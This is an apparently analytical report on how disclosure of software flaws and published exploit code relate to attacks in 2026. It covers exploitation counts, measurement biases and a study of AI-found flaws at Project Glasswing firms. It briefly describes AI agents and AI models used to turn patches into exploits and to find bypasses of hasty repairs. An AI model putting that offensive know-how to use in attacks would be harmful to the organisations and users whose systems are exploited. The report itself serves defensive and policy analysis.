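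These figures don't show that hints help defenders more than attackers. The whole gain in repair came from one pair of runs, and if one of the two attacks that got worse had stayed the same, the average change for attacks would have been zero. In at least five of the attack comparisons, the two runs also differed in their settings. The model averaged only 0.12 on attacks, so the tasks may have been too hard for a hint to matter. Anthropic's tests measured what models can do with a patch, but not how much of the success was due to the patch. Heldt and colleagues tested how much difference a hint makes, which is more useful for judging disclosure, but they had too few runs to tell.

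Another of their experiments is more worrying for defenders who rely on quick repairs by AI. An attacking agent could read each repair before trying again. The defending agent won only two of the 117 rounds in which it changed the code. The attacker also won if the repair broke the program, so many of its wins may have involved no new exploit, and successive rounds built on one another. But in at least one round, the attacker read a repair that had stopped the original exploit and found another way in. A hasty patch can therefore reveal where a flaw is without removing it.

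### Published exploit code

With working exploit code, an attacker may only have to choose targets, especially once someone adds the code to a toolkit such as Metasploit, which lets people run exploits they couldn't have written. Most published code is harder to use. Project Zero says almost all of its own demonstrations would need substantial work before anyone could use them in a real attack. Defenders also use published code to check whether a patch works, to write detection rules and to convince managers that an update is urgent.

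Most flaws never get a published exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, checked 75,807 flaws against two public archives over six years and found exploits for 3,164, or about 4%. The median time to publication of these exploits was two days but the mean was 91, as would happen if eight in ten appeared on day 2 and the other two after about 15 months. Exploits were therefore already being published quickly before language models. Unit 42 likewise found that most exploits came out within a week of the patch.

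Counts of published exploit code depend on where researchers look and what they include. Cyentia Institute's *The Evolving CVE Landscape* finds that newer code tends to appear on the code-sharing site GitHub instead of in Exploit-DB, so a study that relies on older archives misses more of it each year. For flaws that companies found with AI, Mosk also counts templates for Nuclei, a program that scans for vulnerable machines.

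*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that, among flaws attackers are known to have exploited, public exploit code took an average of 2.3 years to appear for those published in 2018 and about three hours for those published in 2026. But the data end on 1 July 2026, so code for a 2018 flaw had more than seven years to appear, while code for a 2026 flaw had six months at most. An exploit published in 2028 for a January 2026 flaw would raise the 2026 average. The delay has probably shrunk, but measuring by how much would require comparing the same number of months after publication for each year's flaws.

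### Does the code cause the attacks?

The largest reported effect of exploit code comes from Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with published code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, and the attacks reached six times as many organisations. Attackers also exploited a larger share of the flaws with published code, 20% compared with 2.6% of those without. Out of every 10,000 flaws, 650 had published code, 370 were exploited, and 130 fell into both groups.

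In the same figures, nearly two thirds of the exploited flaws had no published exploit code, so attackers often act without it. Four fifths of the flaws that did have published code had no recorded attacks.

Researchers may prefer to write code for flaws that attackers would want anyway. A flaw in a program that runs on millions of servers will attract both groups. Sometimes researchers publish code because they have already caught attackers using it. Householder and colleagues found that a flaw's severity score made only a slight difference to whether anyone published an exploit, but that people were much more likely to publish one for some kinds of mistake than for others. When Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute repeated their comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run commands on a remote machine, the gap doubled to nearly 30 times. The kind of flaw therefore probably doesn't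 explain the whole gap, but the popularity of the software still could.

They considered another explanation, that published code only makes attacks easier to detect. If so, many attacks should have shown up on the day a signature came out, but less than 0.2% of the recorded activity did. That is weak evidence against the explanation, because the data covered two years and a single day would have accounted for only 0.14% of attacks arriving at a steady rate. It is more informative that 17% of the flaws had their first recorded attack on the day of the signature, which suggests that attacks on about one flaw in six had already begun. However, signatures tended to come out later when the code appeared before the patch, whereas the detection explanation requires them to come out earlier.

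Pauley and colleagues could search past traffic for attacks made before a detection signature existed. Exploit code was public before the first recorded attack for only 39% of their 63 flaws, so the earliest attackers usually wrote their own or got it privately. But 95% of the 146,000 attack attempts came after the code was public. A few skilled people seem to attack first, and many more follow once they can copy an exploit.

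The 95% figure doesn't establish this, though it may be right. Attacks on a flaw can continue for years. If someone publishes code on day 10 and attackers make ten attempts a day for 400 days, 97.5% of the attempts will come after publication even if the code had no effect. Traffic did peak soon after disclosure, but so did advisories, patches and news coverage, so the effect of the code is hard to separate from theirs.

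The PHP leaks provide more direct evidence of copying. After the patch came out, more exploit code appeared within hours, and Amazon saw attackers use it against its honeypots almost immediately. Those attacks depended on published code, but the attackers might have written their own a little later. Millions of attempts may also include repeated runs of the same few programs.

Language models shorten that delay. If an expert needs a month to write an exploit, a researcher who withholds the code gives some users a month to update, but only an hour against attackers with an AI model that can write the exploit from the patch in that time. Some attackers already use AI this way. Google reported in May 2026 that a hacking group it calls APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploit code worked, according to ITPro's *Google says AI is now being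 used to build zero-days*. The 15-fold difference comes from a period when most attackers had no such help, so it may overstate how much a researcher can prevent today by keeping an exploit private.

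## How many disclosed flaws are attacked now, and how soon?

Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, reports that the number of new CVEs per month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

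VulnCheck counts several times as many. Its report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the CVEs published in those six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. For about 23% of the 495, the evidence dates from the day of publication or earlier. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, compared with 120 in 2025.

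The number of new CVEs kept growing after the summer. In June, FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, expected about 66,000 for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) puts October and November at more than 17,000 each, about four times the monthly average for 2025. By mid-November, VulnCheck had counted over 100,000 since January and added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The ratio of flaws added to that list to new CVEs was still about 1.4%, and the median delay had shortened again.

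These totals imply that VulnCheck added about 83 exploited flaws a month up to June and about 190 a month after that. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's list with three others, showed only 674 new listings by the end of August. If VulnCheck's own total was similar then, about half of its 1,363 entries arrived in the following eleven weeks or so. Attackers may have become much busier, but a jump like that could also come from importing a backlog or from watching more software.

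The number of CVEs is also an unreliable measure, because part of its growth comes from changes in record-keeping. GitHub and VulnCheck have been adding records for old flaws, and more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. Zero Day Clock therefore does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, but it does compare flaws by severity. Of the flaws published since 2016, attackers exploited 2.7% of those rated critical and 0.9% of those rated high within 90 days. Even so, 61% of the exploited flaws were rated below critical, because there are many more of those.

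### Four totals for the same year

Other companies have published their own totals for 2025. Rapid7, a security company, counted 146 exploited flaws of high or critical severity. Hive Pro's total was 256, as given in *From 48,000 CVEs to 256 Real Threats*. VulnCheck's total was 884, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

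| Source | Flaws exploited in 2025 | Zero-days among them |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 127 | about 96 (76%) |
| Rapid7 | 146 | – |
| Hive Pro | 256 | 40% to "nearly half" |
| VulnCheck | 884 | at most 29% |

The largest total is seven times the smallest, but Google and Hive Pro report similar numbers of zero-days. Google's average of eight a month gives about 96, and Hive Pro reports somewhat over 100. Their counts differ mainly in n-days. A source that searches more thoroughly for attacks on old, public flaws will report more exploitation, a smaller share of zero-days and longer delays.

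Definitions of a zero-day also differ. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public. VulnCheck's 29% covers flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE appeared. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some of these had already appeared in public advisories and received a CVE only after attackers had used them, so they weren't zero-days.

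The age of the flaws explains part of the gap between 0.23% and 1.4%. Google's percentage, as reported, is the share of flaws disclosed in 2026 that attackers have used so far. VulnCheck divides all newly exploited flaws, including some more than four years old, by the number of new CVEs. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 191 of its 495 flaws for the first half of 2026 had been public for 31 days or less when evidence of exploitation appeared. Counting only those would lower the ratio to about 0.5%, and counting all flaws up to a year old would make it about 1%. The share of flaws disclosed in that half-year that attackers used before the end of June probably lies between the two, so VulnCheck's rate would still be at least twice Google's after adjusting for age.

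The rest of the gap probably comes from where each organisation looks. VulnCheck drew its first reports for the 495 flaws from 79 sources. Two of them, Patchstack and Wordfence, specialise in WordPress, the website-building software, and supplied 90 of the first reports. CISA was first for only 19. VulnCheck's own decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws, and CISA has listed 12 of those. A company that mostly investigates break-ins at large organisations would have little reason to notice an attack on an obscure WordPress plugin.

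A flaw can be called "exploited" on thin evidence. On 8 November 2026 VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software for patients' medical records, and set up decoys running it. Attackers arrived the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). VulnCheck automatically added the eight flaws attacked to its catalogue of exploited flaws, while CISA had listed none of them by early December. The eight entries therefore reflect the activity of perhaps a dozen attackers, or fewer, against machines that held no patients' data.

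Counts of exploited flaws can be too high or too low. In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026), Ryan Dewhurst, who runs the exploitation-tracking company KEVIntel, says he often chases apparent attacks that turn out to be noise, and blames people who ask language models to write exploit code from sketchy details. Dewhurst has also seen vendors list traces of real break-ins in an advisory while denying that anyone had exploited the flaw. Honeypots, which are decoy systems, miss whole categories of attack. Those that Zero Day Clock uses have recorded attempts on 45% of the exploited flaws in network devices, but only 2% of those in operating systems and none in Apple's products.

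### Growth, except in the first month

Google sees exploitation growing, while Garrity describes early exploitation as steady. The two findings are compatible, because Garrity's "steady" refers only to flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. There were roughly 200 of these in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The older figures are presumably for the first halves of those years, because VulnCheck's breakdown implies 336 for the whole of 2025. Halving the 2025 totals gives a fuller comparison:

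| Age of flaw at first known exploitation | Average half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 days or less, including before publication | 168 | 191 |
| 32 days to one year | 114 | 156 |
| More than one year | 160 | 148 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

VulnCheck's total therefore grew by 12%, and most of the growth was in flaws between one month and one year old.

Google found much faster growth, from 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so n-days must have risen from two or three a month to about seven. Google suggests that attackers may be using language models to turn patches and announcements into exploits. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the zero-day count jumped to 22 in August, and without that month the average would have been between nine and ten.

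Google warns that vendors' release schedules and bursts of attacker activity can sway such small monthly counts, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). At the 2025 rate, Google would have counted about 85 exploited flaws in eight months. Chance would be very unlikely to raise that to 141 if each flaw were an independent event, but one group often exploits several flaws in the same product. And CISA's catalogue showed no rise by July, according to *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

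The number of exploited flaws has grown, but the risk per flaw has probably changed little on Google's count. Google's 127 exploited flaws for 2025 are 0.26% of the roughly 48,000 CVEs published that year, compared with 0.23% for 2026. The 2026 figure will rise as attackers get to flaws from the summer. On VulnCheck's count, the risk per flaw had fallen by June. The average severity of new flaws may also have changed, which would alter what a constant rate means.

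### Why new flaws always look quickly exploited

Estimates of the time to exploit differ even more than the counts. For 2025, VulnCheck gives a median of 120 days. The security company Flashpoint gives an average of 44 days, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* (2026). Rapid7 reports a median of five days from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalogue. Recorded Future, another security company, told Bloomberg that attackers took an average of 72 hours in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026.

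The choice of flaws can produce such differences even within one catalogue. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, measured the same interval as Rapid7 for 1,732 flaws in CISA's catalogue and found a median of 242 days. CISA listed 45% of them more than a year after publication, and 25% more than three and a half years after. Heaton included flaws of every age, including the backlog CISA loaded on the catalogue's first day. Rapid7's five days would make sense if it counted only recently published flaws.

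Restricting the count to recent flaws creates a bias that no amount of accurate dating can remove. Suppose that out of each batch of new flaws, attackers eventually exploit ten, and that the delays are always the same: −30, −10, 0, 2, 5, 20, 90, 400, 800 and 1,500 days. A negative number means that attackers used the flaw before publication. A researcher who looks at four batches on 1 July 2026 would find this:

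| Batch published | Days since publication | Exploited so far | Mean delay (days) | Median delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2020 | 2,373 | 10 | 278 | 12.5 |
| 1 January 2025 | 546 | 8 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 1 January 2026 | 181 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 June 2026 | 30 | 6 | −2 | 1 |

The mean delay seems to fall from nine months to below zero, although attackers have behaved the same way throughout. The slow cases in the newer batches haven't happened yet, a problem statisticians call censoring. Censoring also affected the exploit-code delays in *Certifying Ghosts*. If every batch is observed for the same 30 days, attackers have exploited six flaws in each, and the trend disappears.

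As with published exploit code, a few slow cases raise the mean far above the median. In the oldest batch, the slowest flaw alone accounts for 150 of the mean's 278 days. Zero-days lower the mean. If attackers had used the first flaw in secret for 300 days instead of 30, the mean for the newest batch would drop to −47 days, while the median would stay at one. A negative mean therefore doesn't show that attackers usually strike before publication, which they did for only two of the six flaws in that batch.

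The early version of Zero Day Clock made this mistake. It grouped flaws by the year in their CVE number. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives its medians as 771 days for 2018, 84 days for 2021, six days for 2023 and four hours for 2024. Tom's Hardware (2026) repeated a similar claim, that the mean fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. But in March 2026, when the chart was circulating, nobody could have observed a delay of more than about 14 months for a flaw published in 2025, so the chart couldn't have shown a median of 771 days for that year even if attackers had slowed to their 2018 pace.

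The chart also mixed attacks with the publication of exploit code. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) quotes the chart's stated aim of measuring the time to "confirmed exploitation", but the chart's sources included an archive of exploit code. Zero Day Clock has since changed its method. Its comparison by severity now gives every year's flaws the same 90-day window, and it states that its listings show when a catalogue added a flaw, not when attacks began.

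Rapid7's latest quarterly figures also need careful reading. In the third quarter of 2026, it tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity. The average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days, and 71% of the exploitation came within a week (Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026)). If the average is a mean, a single flaw that had been public for a year would have added more than eight days to it. Rapid7's sample must then have included almost no old flaws, unless zero-days exploited long before disclosure offset them. By contrast, VulnCheck found that 30% of newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year were over a year old.

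An older series from Mandiant, which Google now owns, shows how much zero-days can affect the average time to exploit. Casey Charrier and Robert Weiner of Mandiant tracked 138 flaws that were disclosed and exploited in 2023. They reported an average of five days, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy. But 97 of the flaws were zero-days. If each of those counted as zero days, the other 41 would need to average only about 17 days to give an overall average of five. Charrier and Weiner called their results conservative because the date of first exploitation is rarely public, or is known only to the month or quarter.

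### A younger pile of flaws

VulnCheck avoids the censoring problem by grouping flaws by when the evidence of exploitation appeared, so it still counts flaws that took a long time to be exploited. That makes its decline from 120 days to 80 more credible than the steep drops above. But this method is also biased when the number of new flaws is growing.

Suppose attackers start using ten of every 1,000 published flaws in each of the first three years after publication. At 1,000 new flaws a year, the catalogue gains 30 entries annually, a third of them for new flaws. If publication then doubles, the catalogue gains 40 entries that year, half of them for new flaws. The median delay falls even though attackers treat each flaw as before. CVE numbers grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so this effect could explain some of the drop VulnCheck reported. It also fits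 the growth in flaws between a month and a year old.

Faster cataloguing could also explain some of it. Garrity says the delay ends at the earliest evidence of exploitation, but code on VulnCheck's research site measures it to the day the company added the flaw to its list. If VulnCheck now hears about attacks sooner, the measured delay would shrink even if attackers' behaviour hadn't changed.

The underlying dates are often missing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy studied 3,758 exploited flaws and showed how often a catalogue date is used in place of an attack date. They could date disclosure for 98% of the flaws but a patch for only 16%. After excluding backlogs and dates too vague to put in order, they could tell for only 366 flaws whether evidence of a patch or of exploitation came first. Evidence of a patch came first for 307 of these. For the other 59, it came a median of 7.6 days after evidence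 of exploitation.

They also kept flaws exploited before disclosure separate from the rest, because an average across both groups would describe neither. The median gap was 298 days when evidence of exploitation followed disclosure, and 4.3 days when it came first, which they could establish for only 69 flaws. The 298 days probably overstates how long attackers take, because most of the dates are when a flaw was listed as exploited, which can be later than the first attack. But claims of a median in hours go well beyond what the records support, because three quarters of the 590 flaws with dates for both exploitation and a patch had at least one date known only to the day.

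### A ceiling, but no comparison

Like Mitra and Ransbotham's alerts, these totals include no secret flaws for comparison. Publication and exploitation both rose in 2026, but the same AI tools can help both those who report flaws and those who attack them. The two would then rise together even if publishing a flaw had no effect on whether anyone attacked it.

The totals do give a rough upper limit on how many flaws were first exploited because of disclosure, since disclosure can't have caused the first attack on a flaw that attackers were already using. About 88 of the 141 exploited flaws Google counted were zero-days. That leaves about 53 whose first exploitation disclosure could have caused, or roughly one in 1,100 of the flaws disclosed. (Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if it was exploited before a patch was available, so a few of the 88 may also have been public before anyone attacked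 them.) The same subtraction on VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 leaves 379 flaws, equivalent to about one for every 90 CVEs published. The true numbers could be lower, because attackers would have found some of these flaws without help, or higher, because some exploitation goes unnoticed.

Very fast attacks look like better evidence that attackers respond to announcements. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller, and its decoys recorded the first attempt 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database. It's hard to believe this was a coincidence, but the decoys may have missed earlier attacks elsewhere. In the OpenEMR case, VulnCheck put its decoys online only after publishing the flaws, so they could not have recorded any earlier attacks.

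## Did the surge of AI-found flaws in 2026 bring more attacks?

Disclosures and exploitation both rose in 2026, but AI may have driven each separately. To find out whether the extra disclosures attracted attackers, researchers would ideally compare software companies that were given a powerful tool for finding flaws with similar companies that weren't. Anthropic created conditions close to these in April 2026, though not as an experiment.

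### Thirteen firms with a new model

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, the model that later turned Firefox and Windows patches into exploits in Anthropic's tests. Given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. Anthropic didn't offer it to the public. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Anthropic itself, could use it to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations joined in June.

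Mosk compared these 13 firms with two other groups. The first is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, which never gained access because Anthropic's terms bar them from all its models. The second is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. They are more like the Glasswing firms, but some may have joined in June, so the comparison with them stops in May.

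The design is difference-in-differences: how much more did disclosures grow at the Glasswing firms than at the others? For each firm and month, Mosk's model is

log(1 + N) = a + d + β · access + noise

N is the number of flaws in the firm's products published that month. The constant a differs between firms, to allow for Microsoft always publishing more than Lenovo. The constant d differs between months and accounts for anything that affected all firms alike. Access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth that came with access. This works only if disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. As a check, Mosk pretended the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

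Compared with the Chinese firms, disclosures more than doubled (β = 0.784, and e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). That is about 36 more flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Most of the extra flaws don't seem to come from a backlog, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32.

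Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew by only about 40%. One reason may be Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February and which the Chinese firms couldn't use either. When Mosk allows for a separate jump in February, the increase linked to Mythos Preview falls from about 120% to about 63%. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 unnamed organisations at the launch. If some of the 26 comparison firms were among them, the comparison with those firms understates the effect. Whichever model found the flaws, the Glasswing firms published far more of them than before, and attackers could read all of these disclosures.

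### A smaller share exploited

Mosk used the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues to check whether the first evidence of an attack on each flaw came within one, two or three months of publication. The analysis counts only flaws that had been public for the whole period, which avoids the bias that makes new flaws look quickly exploited. The estimates adjust for severity, the kind of mistake and whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network.

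| Share of Glasswing flaws | Compared with | Before the launch | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | Chinese firms | 1.42% | −0.92 | −1.77 to −0.07 |
| | Non-Chinese firms | 1.64% | −0.61 | −1.67 to +0.45 |
| Exploited within three months | Chinese firms | 1.73% | −0.78 | −1.82 to +0.25 |
| | Non-Chinese firms | 1.89% | −1.24 | −2.23 to −0.25 |
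| Already exploited when published | Chinese firms | 1.20% | −0.85 | −1.56 to −0.14 |
| | Non-Chinese firms | 1.42% | −0.87 | −1.64 to −0.11 |

(The intervals here and below follow from Mosk's standard errors. The starting shares differ because the two comparisons cover different months.)

Mosk's summary reports that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but Mosk calls the decline suggestive, not established. The one-month drop is statistically significant only against the Chinese firms, and the three-month drop only against the non-Chinese ones. The three-month comparison includes only eight exploited flaws on the Chinese side, partly because attacks on Chinese products come to light slowly. The first evidence of exploitation appears a median of 175 days after publication for the Chinese firms, compared with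 the day of publication for the Glasswing firms. The standard errors may also be too small because the programme has only 13 firms.

### The same attacks among more flaws

The share can fall because attackers exploit fewer flaws, or because firms publish many more flaws that nobody attacks. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 344 flaws a month in total, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those, or 1.9%, within three months. If the firms published two thirds more, 573 a month, and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall to 1.1%.

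This dilution seems to have happened. Mosk finds that the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month after the launch. Disclosures rose by more than two thirds, to about 675 a month in April and May, which would bring the share exploited to just below 1%. Dilution on that scale would account for about three quarters of the three-month drop measured against the non-Chinese firms, and the rest is well within the margin of error.

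Relative to the non-Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code hardly changed, so the number with such code grew by about two thirds, roughly in step with disclosures. People who write exploit code kept up with the extra flaws, but attackers apparently didn't. Mosk suggests that attackers can handle only a limited number of flaws and choose those likely to bring the best return.

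The extra flaws also looked as dangerous as the old ones. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams, publishes a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will use each flaw in the next 30 days. The average estimate for Glasswing flaws didn't change after the launch, which implied that exploitation would grow with disclosures. However, early forecasts depend largely on features such as the kind of mistake and whether exploit code exists, so they don't show that attackers were interested.

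### Did defenders get there first?

Anthropic gave the model to defenders so that they could find flaws before attackers did. If this worked, attackers should have had fewer zero-days to use against the Glasswing firms. The share of flaws that attackers were already using at publication fell by 60 to 70%, but it would almost certainly have fallen even if attackers had as many zero-days as ever. Companies often learn about a zero-day by catching someone using it, whereas they can find flaws by reading code without any attack taking place. Adding hundreds of flaws found by reading code raises the total, which lowers the share that are zero-days.

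The number of zero-days is a better test, and Mosk found no clear change in it. The estimate is a fall of 29%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 73% to a rise of 84%. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and before the programme began, attackers had probably already developed most of the ones they used in the summer. Any benefit would therefore take longer than six months to show.

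According to Mosk's summary, AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. As far as anyone can tell, attackers weren't using the extra flaws, but we don't know how many they would ever have found. If they would have found none, fixing those flaws prevented no attacks. The older studies of rediscovery suggest that attackers would have found some, but their estimates vary too widely for us to calculate how many attacks the extra disclosures prevented.

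### Three extra flaws in two months

Subtracting the table's zero-day rows from its three-month rows isolates the flaws first exploited after publication, which matter most for disclosure. Their share fell by 0.37 points from 0.46% relative to the non-Chinese firms, but rose by 0.07 points from 0.53% relative to the Chinese firms. If the second result is right, the number of flaws attacked after publication grew at least as fast as disclosures did, so the extra disclosures did not dilute them.

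Mosk also estimated changes in the number of flaws per firm, using only the non-Chinese comparison:

| Number of Glasswing flaws | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Exploited within two months | −20% | −61% to +63% |
| Exploited within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
| Already exploited when published | −29% | −73% to +84% |
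| First exploited in the three months after publication | −20% | −78% to +191% |
| With public exploit code within three months | +65% | −2% to +179% |

Mosk concludes that these counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. That is correct for all flaws exploited within two or three months, but for flaws first exploited after publication, the interval includes almost a tripling.

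The estimates are this vague because the expected effect is tiny. At the old rate of 0.46%, attackers would have exploited 1.5 of the roughly 330 extra flaws a month after publication, or three over April and May. In those two months, attackers exploited a total of about 13 Glasswing flaws within three months of publication, and chance alone could easily move that total by three or four. The study would probably have detected a large rise in attacks, but it could easily have missed the small rise expected from publishing more flaws.

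The study may also have missed some attacks. Among exploited Glasswing flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter had no evidence of exploitation until more than three months after publication. Security teams at the Glasswing firms also discover some of the attacks themselves, and they might have noticed fewer if they were busy with a flood of AI reports. Mosk found a similar pattern using only CISA's list, which depends less on any single company's reports, so reduced detection probably doesn't explain the whole result.

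The programme may have pushed attacks towards other companies. After the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many as before in the software of other non-Chinese vendors. If attackers used some of those flaws, the attacks would be counted in the comparison group, making the Glasswing firms look better. But some of the researchers' shift began before the launch, and the monthly estimates are imprecise.

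The Glasswing firms normally published a flaw together with a fix. Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs, either at the firms or at the Linux distributors that pass fixes on to users. The results therefore describe a surge of coordinated disclosure by rich companies, and an equal surge of flaws published without patches could have done much more harm. The results also exclude flaws still waiting for a fix. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk estimated roughly 470 extra disclosures a month.

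### Fourteen out of 1,061

A simpler approach is to list flaws that AI found and check how many of them attackers have used. Garrity of VulnCheck combined a personal list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list kept by researchers at Berkeley. By July 2026 the two lists held 1,061 flaws, and VulnCheck's catalogue showed evidence of exploitation for 14 of them, or 1.3%. Garrity says the affected products include Windows, the Linux kernel and the website software Ghost.

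Garrity points out that 1.3% is close to VulnCheck's overall ratio of 1.4% and sees no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws. For newly published flaws alone, the share exploited was probably between 0.5% and 1%. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so attackers may exploit them as often as other flaws or several times as often. Some of the 1,061 AI-found flaws may also have been public for longer than six months, which would have given attackers more time.

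The figures for Anthropic alone are even less informative. Anthropic said that Claude had produced 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, one of which attackers had exploited. With one case in 126, the true rate of exploitation could be almost zero or more than 4%. Garrity concludes that the warnings about AI-found flaws were overhyped relative to the evidence so far. That may be a fair criticism of Anthropic's publicity, but more than 99% of the findings had no CVE yet, and we can't learn how attackers respond to disclosure from findings that are still secret.

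Both lists include a flaw only if someone credited an AI system with finding it. Google warned, ITPro reports, that public data greatly undercount AI discoveries, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. Attackers then have no published description to study, and users don't need to install a patch. Including these flaws would probably lower the exploited share.

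### Serious flaws draw attackers quickly

Google's data are more worrying. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that 50% of the flaws Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine over a network, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium risk and 39% low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium, so AI-found flaws were apparently no more likely to be among the most serious.

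Google thinks the difference largely reflects which products people use AI to search. A company that pays to search its login system and network equipment will find more dangerous flaws than a hobbyist who scans website plugins, regardless of which tools they use. Whatever the reason, if AI adds mainly the kind of flaw attackers want, a surge of AI discoveries could bring more attacks than an equal number of average flaws would.

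There is a hint of this in Help Net Security's figures for exploitation by risk. Attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rates high risk in all of 2025, and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting these from Google's totals leaves 99 other exploited flaws in 2025 and 66 in 2026, or 8.25 a month in both periods. All the growth in the monthly rate therefore came from high-risk flaws, and disclosures of those rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the company's view that attackers were quickly exploiting dangerous flaws, and that a flood of new zero-days wasn't behind the increase.

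We would expect this if disclosing more serious flaws led to more attacks. But the reported figures don't show how many of the 75 flaws AI found, and attackers may have become better at exploiting serious flaws for other reasons. If Google raises a flaw's rating after seeing attacks on it, some of the growth would come from those changes in rating.

The clearest case involves BeyondTrust, whose software lets support staff control other people's computers remotely. An AI agent built by the security company Hacktron found a flaw that let anyone run commands on the system without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The attackers gave themselves greater privileges, stole data and installed programs, including some that mine cryptocurrency.

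The short delay suggests that at least some of the groups learned about the flaw from its disclosure. The fact that AI found it may have mattered little to them, since software that gives access to many companies would attract attackers however the flaw was found. BeyondTrust wasn't among the 13 Glasswing firms, so the case doesn't contradict Mosk. Google describes the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

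The PHP flaws of October 2026 came too late for Mosk's exploitation figures, which cover only flaws that had been public for at least a month by 28 October. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a fix nor a way to exploit it. Researchers at Calif started searching with OpenAI's tools on 30 July and identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August. The problem would arguably have stayed harmless without AI. The early attack on an Amazon decoy doesn't show whether this is true, because Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had got the details.

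Few of the attempted PHP attacks are confirmed to have succeeded. In the main exception, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), attackers combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to take full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. An exploit written for one server seldom works on another, because the memory layout depends on the version of PHP and the programs running on it.

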